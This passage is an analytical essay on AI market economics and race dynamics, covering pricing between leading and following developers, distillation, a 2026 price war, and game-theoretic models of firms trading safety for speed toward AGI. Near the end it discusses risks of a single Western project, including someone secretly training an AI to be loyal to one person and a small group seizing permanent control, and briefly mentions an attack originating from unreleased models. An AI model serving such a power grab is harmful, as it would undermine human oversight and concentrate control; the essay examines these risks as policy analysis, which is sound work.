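Suppose a customer values a job at $10 if the leader's model does it and at $7 if the follower's model does it, and that running either model costs $1 per job. If the follower sells at cost, the customer gains $6 by buying from it. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge at most $4. If the follower's model improves until its work is worth $9.50, the customer gains $8.50 by buying from the follower, and the leader can charge at most $1.50. The leader's profit per job drops from $3 to 50 cents, although its own model is as good as before.

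The leader can charge at most the follower's price plus the difference in value between the two models. Suppose the follower charges $1. If both models improve until the leader's work is worth $20 and the follower's is worth $17, the leader can still charge only $4, and customers get all the value added by the improvement.

A follower that sells at cost is the worst case for the leader. If the follower instead charges $3, the leader can charge $6. The difference in value between the two models also varies from job to job. The leader can charge up to $10 where only its model can do the work, but no more than the follower where both do it equally well.

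The leader also has to recover its development costs before the follower catches up. If a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $3 per job, the leader needs to sell two billion jobs. That is about 333 million a month with a six-month lead, or 667 million a month with a three-month lead.

### Cheaper tokens, bigger bills

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

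Both of those models came from OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leaders' own models are getting cheaper too. The pricing example supports this up to a point. If the cost of a job falls from $1 to 10 cents for both developers, the most the leader can charge falls from $4 to $3.10, but its profit is still $3. Falling prices are therefore poor evidence that profits are disappearing. A narrowing difference in quality would be better evidence.

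Estimates of how fast prices are falling also depend on what they measure. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected the listed prices of 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, while prices adjusted for quality fell by about 52% a year. This is much slower than Roodman's 92%, probably because Roodman looked only at the cheapest way to reach each score. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at length and use more tokens. The quality-adjusted estimate changed considerably when Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data.

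Watkins explains how bills can rise while prices fall. If the price of a unit of AI work drops from a dollar to ten cents, but a job that took one unit now takes 50, the customer pays five dollars instead of one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that usage through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

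The newest abilities stay expensive even as older ones get cheaper. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2021, and three years later other models matched it for six cents. But OpenAI's first frontier reasoning model also launched at $60. A leader can keep charging high prices if it keeps releasing better models, so its profit depends on how long rivals take to match each one.

### How far behind the followers are

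In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before each open-weight model's release a public proprietary model had first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon's Ergo | 175 |

Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and the last two models in late 2026, so the lag of open-weight models shows no clear trend. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

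Epoch AI found that open models lagged proprietary ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. It counted an open model as having caught up when the older proprietary model was no longer significantly better. When it required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Both the four-month and six-month figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on, and because the leading laboratories do not release all their best models.

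The lag is also longer for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking, and the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). By all these measures, the leaders are well short of the 18-month lead in Watkins's second scenario.

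How much more the leading developer can charge depends on the customer's task as well as the length of its lead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best proprietary models can handle tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, and that open models can do the same about four months later. Both kinds can handle shorter tasks, so a customer with a two-hour job may see almost no difference in value, while one with a 12-hour job may have only one seller to buy from.

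### How followers copy

Followers learn from published research, from the staff they hire and from the leader's own products. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. This avoids much of the trial and error that the leader had to pay for.

The answers are cheap to collect. According to Alderson, a software developer who writes about the economics of AI, Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that price, a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $500,000, a tiny fraction of what a leading laboratory spends on compute.

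Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether developers short of compute could make up for it with distillation and talent. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because the follower's model learns to do what the leader's model already does. The leader can make copying harder by hiding its model's reasoning or closing suspicious accounts. It can also keep the model internal, as Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly do with their strongest models, but then customers can't pay to use it.

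### The price war of 2026

Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released competitive models within eight days in July 2026. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports that SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and was competitive with it on coding tests. The American leaders soon cut some of their prices, while DeepSeek and Moonshot raised theirs. The table shows how output prices changed.

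| Model | Earlier price per million output tokens | Price in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 | $1.20 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $20, for three months |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | $7.50 (previous version) | $3.75 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 | $10 | $10, after dropping a planned rise of 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $50 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 | new version | $4.25, or $0.20 if Meta may train on the customer's data |
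| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | new model | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.87 | $3.96 at peak times, $1.98 otherwise |

Kimi K3's output cost more than 3.5 times as much as its predecessor's, according to 虎嗅网's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026). OpenAI at first cut prices only on its cheaper models, as IT之家's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026) noted on 4 August, but less than three weeks later it also cut the price of Sol.

This is roughly the pattern expected from the pricing example, because the leader has to charge less and the follower can charge more as the difference in quality shrinks. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, also blames Chinese competition for the American cuts. OpenAI said its models had become cheaper to run. Both explanations are probably true, since lower costs made it easier for OpenAI to match its rivals' prices.

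DeepSeek had evidently been charging less than customers would pay. Its annualised revenue more than doubled within a few months to $1 billion, helped by the price rise (*The Information's DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the company aims to recover the cost of its equipment within ten months (Zhou 2026, in a newsletter article also called *The Price of Intelligence*). If the equipment lasts five years, it brings in six times what it cost, which means a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of about 83%. The reported margin on DeepSeek's sales of model access from January to July was 82.9%. These figures make it hard to believe the industry insider who had told Global Times, for *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*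 (2026), that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity alone.

A follower that charges so far above cost lets the leader charge much more too. In the earlier example, a follower with costs of $1 and a margin of 82.9% would charge about $5.85, so the leader could charge up to $8.85 instead of $4.

Running a model costs money even when its weights are free. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a lot of hardware. Zhou uses a chip distributor's test to estimate that processing a million input tokens and a million output tokens costs about $17.70 on rented chips. Moonshot charges $18 for the same number of tokens. Moonshot's own costs are probably lower, but a company that rented chips to resell K3 could hardly charge less than Moonshot does.

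DeepSeek, which did most to undercut the leading developers, has now lost its own price lead to followers. *压力给到梁文锋一边了* (宋, 2026) reports that Zhipu charges 2.8 yuan per million output tokens for a model comparable to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which costs 4 yuan even off-peak. DeepSeek's position in quality rankings has fallen too. When its R1 model came out in January 2025, it ranked second in the world on a quality index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By October 2026, V4.1 Flash was 14th on the firm's current index. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because Flash is a small model and DeepSeek had not updated its flagship for months.

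### Whether the leaders' business has failed

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that the business of building large general-purpose models and selling access to them had failed by March 2026. Most training data comes from the public internet, and DeepSeek published the techniques that made its training cheap. Its R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, although Dario Amodei had projected that frontier training runs would soon cost billions. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which Grogan takes as proof that a developer no longer needs a huge pretraining run to reach the frontier.

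Grogan thinks circular finance hid this weakness. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which spent heavily on Amazon's chips and cloud. Each new investment raised Anthropic's valuation and gave it more money to spend with Amazon. By February 2026 Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion, using its own assumptions. Grogan expects these valuations to collapse and the profits to go to companies that build applications on interchangeable models.

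Most of what has happened since March counts against his argument. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to about $1.7 trillion in November, when stock market buyers set the price. Commodity pricing should have pushed down its gross margin, but 张, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, gives Anthropic's margin as 40% in 2025, with a forecast of 63% for 2026.

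DeepSeek is now a weaker example of cheap AI. It spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on chips, servers and other infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, nine times as much as in all of 2025. Its revenue over those months was about $70 million, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*.

Grogan's argument about competition has held up better. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work. In August Alderson cited a Financial Times report that Fable 5 was struggling to attract users because it was too expensive. He thought most work by AI agents no longer needed a frontier model, though he allowed that the leaders might make another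 leap. Anthropic's later growth shows that its business was not over in March, but the company may still lack lasting protection from competitors, because customers may not have switched yet.

### What keeps customers from switching

A company that has built a product on one model has learned where that model fails and how to instruct it, and would have to repeat some of this work to switch to another. If switching cost $2 per job in the earlier example, the leader could charge $6 instead of $4.

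Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a developer that expects a competitor to arrive later. The developer chooses a fee and how openly to share its model and tools. Openness makes the model easier for customers to adapt, so they use it more and learn more about it. But they could then reuse the tools and knowledge they gain with the competitor's model.

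When customers learn little that applies only to a developer's model, the developer can't keep them for long, so it shares everything and charges a high fee while it can. When they learn somewhat more, it keeps the high fee but is less open, to make switching harder. When they learn a great deal, it lowers the fee to get them started and can be more open, because their experience ties them to the model. Meta has also changed its policy over time, giving away its Llama models through 2025 but launching Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

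Customers are harder to keep if what they learned using one model also applies to another. This could be a problem for anyone selling AGI, because an AI that can do most office work could presumably also rewrite a customer's software to use a competitor's model. Selling products built on the model offers some protection. Big Technology notes that Anthropic now sells a mix of its own products and access to its models, whereas a year earlier it mostly sold access. But a laboratory that relies on products has to compete with other software companies.

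### Why developers enter a market with thin margins

Following costs less than leading because the follower already knows that the goal can be reached, and often roughly how to reach it. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about an eleventh of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. The models scored 148 and 150 respectively on Epoch's capabilities index, a difference within the margin of error. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and neither estimate includes failed experiments. If the GPT-5 figure is roughly right, Moonshot could recover the cost of its final training run with about a tenth of the profit OpenAI would need to recover its own. DeepSeek's recent spending suggests that following may become more expensive.

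Other companies gain when models are cheap, even if the developers earn little. Suppose a job uses $2 of compute and the model's developer adds a $6 margin. If competition cuts that margin to $1, the price falls from $8 to $3 and customers buy more jobs, each of which still needs $2 of compute. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted by Big Technology, said that a market with two or three laboratories earning 90% margins would be bad for the rest of the industry. He said that anything that lowered those margins would help companies that sell power, chips, cloud services and software. A chipmaker or cloud company therefore has reason to fund several rival developers, or to give away a model of its own. Alibaba, for example, publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud.

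Meta's main business is advertising, so it can use a model to improve its own services without earning much from selling access. It also effectively buys training data by giving a discount to customers who let it train on theirs. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Scientific American that developers with no other business "still make money in a number of ways" from models they give away. Moonshot, for example, sells access to its models through its own service.

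Governments may support developers for reasons unrelated to profit. A government that depends on a foreign company's model can lose access if the company changes its policy, goes bankrupt or falls out with the government. Grogan points out that a government holding the weights can keep using the model whatever happens to the developer. Switzerland has a national model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers. According to Stanford HAI, the Chinese government supports open-weight models, but it is uncertain whether their developers can build lasting businesses.

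Thin margins today also don't rule out large gains later. A developer could lose money on every model it sells and still think a small chance of a lasting lead was worth the losses, if that lead would be valuable enough.

### What self-improving AI would change

So far, people have done much of the work behind each advance, and people at other companies have been able to repeat it within months. If AI systems did the research, the same lead in months could mean a much larger difference in ability. The table shows how many times as capable the leader would be if some measure of capability doubled at a steady rate.

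| Time for capability to double | With a 3-month lead | With a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

In the first row, a follower three months behind could do almost everything the leader could. In the last row, the leader might be able to sell work that no one else could do. The follower would reach the same point three months later, but by then the leader would have advanced further.

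The advantage would grow without limit only if each doubling took less time than the one before. As with Barrat's imaginary AI, a three-month lead would be worth less and less if progress slowed, for instance because no amount of intelligence could shorten the experiments. If progress stopped, the follower would catch up after three months. A temporary advantage could still have lasting effects if the leader used it to sign long contracts with customers or reserve the best chips.

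Differences in computing power would probably widen the gaps between developers. A laboratory with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AI systems as researchers, or give each of them larger experiments. A small team relies on having better people than its rivals, and that would matter less if the leaders could run thousands of copies of a first-rate AI researcher.

But AI systems that do research could also narrow the gaps if developers sold access to them. A follower could rent the leader's best model and use it to help develop its own next model. Naive AI, with a team of only about eight people, already had AI systems do much of the work on its first release. A leader that wanted to prevent followers from doing this would have to keep its best research systems to itself and give up the income. It might still have to sell access if it had data centres to pay for, as Anthropic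 does.

Even a permanent lead over most of the field might not be profitable. If two laboratories began to improve themselves at about the same time, neither could charge much more than the other, however far behind everyone else was. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) gives an example of how quickly the second-best can change. In May, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, and ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly didn't test hacking, so Amodei may still have been right, but few people buy a model for that skill.

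The evidence since 2024 supports the view that rivals catch up, but it comes from a period when AI had not yet taken over the research. Anthropic has warned that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for greatly accelerated progress, so a better test may come soon. Researchers would need to compare how many months rivals lag behind a laboratory before and after its models do most of its research, using private tests and, ideally, the laboratories' unreleased models. They would also need to measure the gap in ability, which could grow even if the lag stayed at three months.

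Prices would provide a separate test. If the first developer is keeping its profit, it should still be able to charge far more than its running costs for an ability a year or two after introducing it. Watkins suggests looking for abilities that no open-weight model has matched after two years. If open-weight models keep arriving about three months behind the leader and customers accept them for the same work, self-improvement will not have given the leader a lasting advantage.

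## Whether more developers make the race more dangerous

If followers stay within a few months of the leader, several developers will be close to AGI at the same time. Competition among them lowers prices for buyers, but having more developers in the race may also make them less careful. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the average risk is higher with five teams than with two. Newer work examines how firms divide their resources, what they gain by arriving first, and how much they know about one another.

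### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes doom less likely but slows the firm down. When the industry's resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until their number passes a critical level, after which they expect to lose but race anyway.

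A much simpler game, with invented formulas and numbers, shows how this can happen. Each of n equal firms spends a share x of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the firms' spending on speed. If it wins, its AGI causes a disaster with probability x. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 1 in a disaster.

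Raising x improves a firm's chance of winning, which adds (n − 1)(1 − x)/(n²x) to its expected payoff per unit of x. It also makes a win less likely to be safe and more likely to be a disaster, which subtracts 2/n per unit. Firms stop raising x where the two amounts are equal, at x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Firms | Spending on speed, and chance of disaster | Each firm's chance of a safe win | Expected value to each firm |
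|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 18% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | 14% | −0.14 |

Adding a fourth firm makes every firm's expected value negative, partly because the others take more risks and partly because each has a smaller chance of the prize. But a firm that left would expect to lose 0.25 instead of 0.09, because its three rivals would still run a 25% risk of disaster. Dziuda gives the same explanation in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026). Firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they compete, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's two developers can also race at an expected loss, but in this model the number of competitors determines whether firms do so.

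### When extra money makes firms safer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

Impatience produces this pattern in the simple game. Suppose firms discount the future at 5% a year, and a firm that spent everything on speed would need 20 years on average to reach AGI. If every firm's resources grow tenfold, that average drops to two years. With two firms, the chance of disaster falls from 23.9% to 21.4%. With three firms it stays at 25%, and with five it rises from 26.7% to 28.2%.

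In a race between two firms, each expects to gain from AGI, so they hurry while they are poor. Once they are rich, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so they can take more care. In a race among five firms, each expects to lose, so each has some reason to go slowly and delay the loss. When all five are rich, holding back delays AGI less, because it will arrive soon whatever any one of them does.

A limit on compute could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pay for safety as well as new capabilities. But nobody knows the critical number for the real industry, and a government that misjudged it could make AGI more dangerous by subsidising or restricting developers.

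A believable promise can also reduce the danger. If one of two firms in the simple game (with no discounting) commits to spending only 10% on speed, its rival does best by cutting its own share from 20% to about 15%. The chance of disaster falls from 20% to 13%, and both firms are better off. Bueno de Mesquita similarly concludes that executives who ask for regulation may want common rules to relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety, so their requests are weak evidence of public spirit.

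### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan estimates how much faster competing laboratories advance than they would under a common rule. The calculation covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its starting figures come from an AI Futures Project scenario in which three competing laboratories each put half their compute into capability research, get through the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

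If the three developers had to spend the same share of compute on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would cut it to 0.06%. The period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. Going slowly is safer in this model because safety knowledge builds up each month and protects every later system.

Gan compares the two cases by how much another month's delay would have to reduce accumulated risk for the laboratories to accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough, which would raise a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 25.06%. Competing laboratories require a reduction of 8.3 points, which would raise the same chance to about 27%.

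The formula for this hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The contest's sensitivity, κ, is 0.075, which means that a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The last term, π, is the prize's share of what the industry is worth at the end, which Gan sets at half. With three laboratories, the 8.3 points have three parts:

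| Source of the hurdle | Points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary impatience | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the danger to the other two laboratories | 0.5 |
| The contest for the prize | 7.5 |

The contest's effect on the chance of catastrophe is less clear-cut, because it depends on whether laboratories already count all the danger from their own research. Removing the contest alone would lower the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each laboratory first had to count all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the total improvement. The contest and the undercounting of danger strengthen each other, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the weight to everything it gains from speed. On average across the two orders, the contest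 accounts for 65% of the improvement, or 44% if the race at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe.

The contest's large share is also partly built in. Gan chose its sensitivity so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on research, and ordinary impatience could not explain so much haste. The results for other numbers of laboratories depend on the same choice:

| Laboratories | Hurdle in points | Compute spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
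|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, competing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3, competing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4, competing | 10.6 | 95%, the most possible | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this calculation each new laboratory brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among more firms. More competitors raise the risk under both assumptions. In the main case, Gan assumes that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, laboratories may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, up to five laboratories.

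The risk depends on the advantage of arriving early as well as on the number of competitors. If that advantage were halved, three laboratories would run a 49% risk, slightly less than the table shows for two. Customers who switch easily to a later model may therefore make the race safer, though less profitable.

Sharing research would go further. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, each one's research would advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead. Gan finds that they would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Today's open-weight developers share much less, because they release a finished model months after the work and keep much of their research private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out.

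### What the White House accord leaves free

Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team make sure the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee provide further oversight. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

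The audits might still lead laboratories to do more safety work. If all three raised safety from 5% to 25% of their compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further, but the laboratories would react to the added safety by racing harder, raising research from 50% to 75% of compute. Under a common rule, the same amount of safety work would bring the chance down to 4.1%. Passing the accord's four layers into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

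A voluntary speed limit would not solve this, because each company would gain by breaking it. If only one laboratory cut its research to 0.06%, its rivals would go from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, and it requires a far greater sacrifice than Anthropic's six-week delay. An agreement that bound everyone could conflict with competition law, and lawyers have said that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set safety standards might raise antitrust concerns.

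Gan's model does not measure how well the audits work. It also leaves out the possibility that a company would find it easier to slow down if audits showed it what its rivals were doing. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results, so rivals may learn little from them.

### Rivals who cannot see one another

A joint slowdown gets harder to trust as the number of developers grows. If each rival is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, a developer with one rival can be 90% confident that the agreement will hold. With five rivals, its confidence drops to 59%.

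The number of developers would matter less if they could watch one another closely. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see immediately when a rival permanently stops development. Beyond a certain level of danger, the last firm still developing would choose to stop, even if its rivals made no further progress. Rivals can foresee this, so any of them can stop first without fearing that the last one will carry on. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms but note that the argument extends to more.

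The argument fails if developers learn too slowly that one of them has stopped. The first to stop then falls behind the others, so they may all keep racing until there is a disaster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can slow down and start again. In this model, a firm that hides its new systems can build a lead before its rival notices. Suppose two firms have agreed to advance at half speed, but one secretly goes at full speed and keeps each new system internal for six months. By the time its rival sees the first sign of cheating and can respond by racing, the cheating firm is ahead by three months of full-speed work. If it can hide its systems for a year, the lead is six months.

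Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden system creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. This makes cheating look safer than it is, since the attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models. A firm that expected its own secret work to be dangerous would have somewhat more reason to keep the agreement. Even so, the frontier companies reportedly have internal models much stronger than the ones they sell, so their rivals may be judging them by systems months out of date.

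Stealth companies and covert programmes make this worse, because outsiders may not know that they need watching. How much danger they add depends on how close they are to the frontier. The models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat all competitors as equals, but a team with a thirtieth of the leader's compute puts little pressure on the leader unless it has found a much better method. A few dozen small firms with no realistic chance of winning probably add less danger than one more company the size of Anthropic. A hidden project could add more danger than its actual progress would alone if its rivals believe it is close.

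Tan expects verification of AGI research to slow developers while they are still building, but to destabilize the final "breakout" stage.

### A race in the laboratory

In all these models, firms calculate what is best for them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people do by pairing them in a simple race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later repeated the game with language models and set out its rules in full.

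In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moves a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also immediately earns more points, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie share them.

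The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points earned in each round. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum has a 30% chance of a setback. The loser keeps the points from each round and never faces a setback.

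These rules imply the following average scores for a player who makes the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, unsafe development is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player choosing between these two strategies does best by matching the rival, so the race becomes a coordination game like the one in the RAND report.

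Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that people's attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The results supported neither prediction. People often played unsafely even when the maximum risk was 90%, about as often as when it was 60%.

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead, but this pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest versions of the analysis, race position had a statistically significant effect only when the researchers accounted for each player's first move, and then only barely (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without it). They had not planned to test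 for this effect, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

If the pattern is real, the number of developers matters, because a larger field has more players who are behind. But the experiment always had two players, so it could not test whether a third would have made the others less careful. It also left out the shared danger that is central to most of the models. A losing player was safe from the setback, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the losers too. A game lasting a few rounds also cannot show how a company would behave with investors to repay, staff who might leave in protest and a government watching. The experiment does suggest that people copy a rival's risk-taking even when only points are at stake.

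Pham and colleagues ran the game with seven language models, varying the number of players from two to five. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as players were added, and the patterns differed from model to model. Models that made unsafe choices equally often overall could respond quite differently to risk, to their opponents' moves and to being behind.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of competition, because the models did not always understand the game. They could recall its rules but were worse at keeping track of the race and calculating expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels on its answers, could alter its later choices even though the game was the same. The payoffs also changed with the number of players. Two players who both choose safe earn one point each per round, but under the formula for larger groups, five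 players who all choose safe lose 0.2 points each. Any difference between races of two and five could therefore come from the payoffs rather than the number of rivals.

### A single Western project

If competition causes the danger, governments could merge the competitors. Forethought examines this idea in a self-described rough research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it could spend more on safety and slow down when its systems became dangerous. Forethought thinks the gain might be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate projects. A merger would also remove the reasons separate projects have to inspect one another's systems and publish safety research.

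Pooling Western compute would speed up American development and might lengthen the US lead over China, giving the US time it could use to pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model's weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. *Against racing to AGI* similarly warns that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment.

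A merged project could be easier to protect from thieves, since it would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects had together.

Forethought's main objection to a single centralised project is the power it would hold. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to stay in business, which gives other people access to them. A single project could keep its best systems for itself and the government it worked with. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing, such as someone secretly training the AI to be loyal to one person. In the worst case, a small group could use the technology to seize permanent control. The project could have formal checks and balances, but Forethought doubts that these would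 hold once the project became very powerful. Its best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad", though it stresses how uncertain this is.

That judgement relies partly on the belief that governments can regulate a race between several companies. The accord of September 2026 supports this belief only weakly, since it lets the companies decide how fast to develop AI. The case for a merger is therefore somewhat stronger than when Forethought wrote, but the danger of concentrated power is no smaller. A binding limit on the pace of several companies would address the race without concentrating power, if governments could agree on one and enforce it.

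A public project that competes with private ones is a less drastic alternative. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can sometimes improve welfare, partly because private firms may become more cautious in response. In the simple game without discounting, suppose a public project that spends only 10% on speed replaces one of three private firms. The other two cut their spending on speed from 25% to 22%, and the chance of disaster falls from 25% to about 20%. But if the public project joins two private firms instead, the chance of disaster stays at about 20%, because its caution just offsets the extra competition.

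If all Western developers merged, at least one rival would remain in China. If Gan's figures for laboratories applied to countries, two competitors would face a 53% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for three. Under a common rule, the two could reduce it to 6%.
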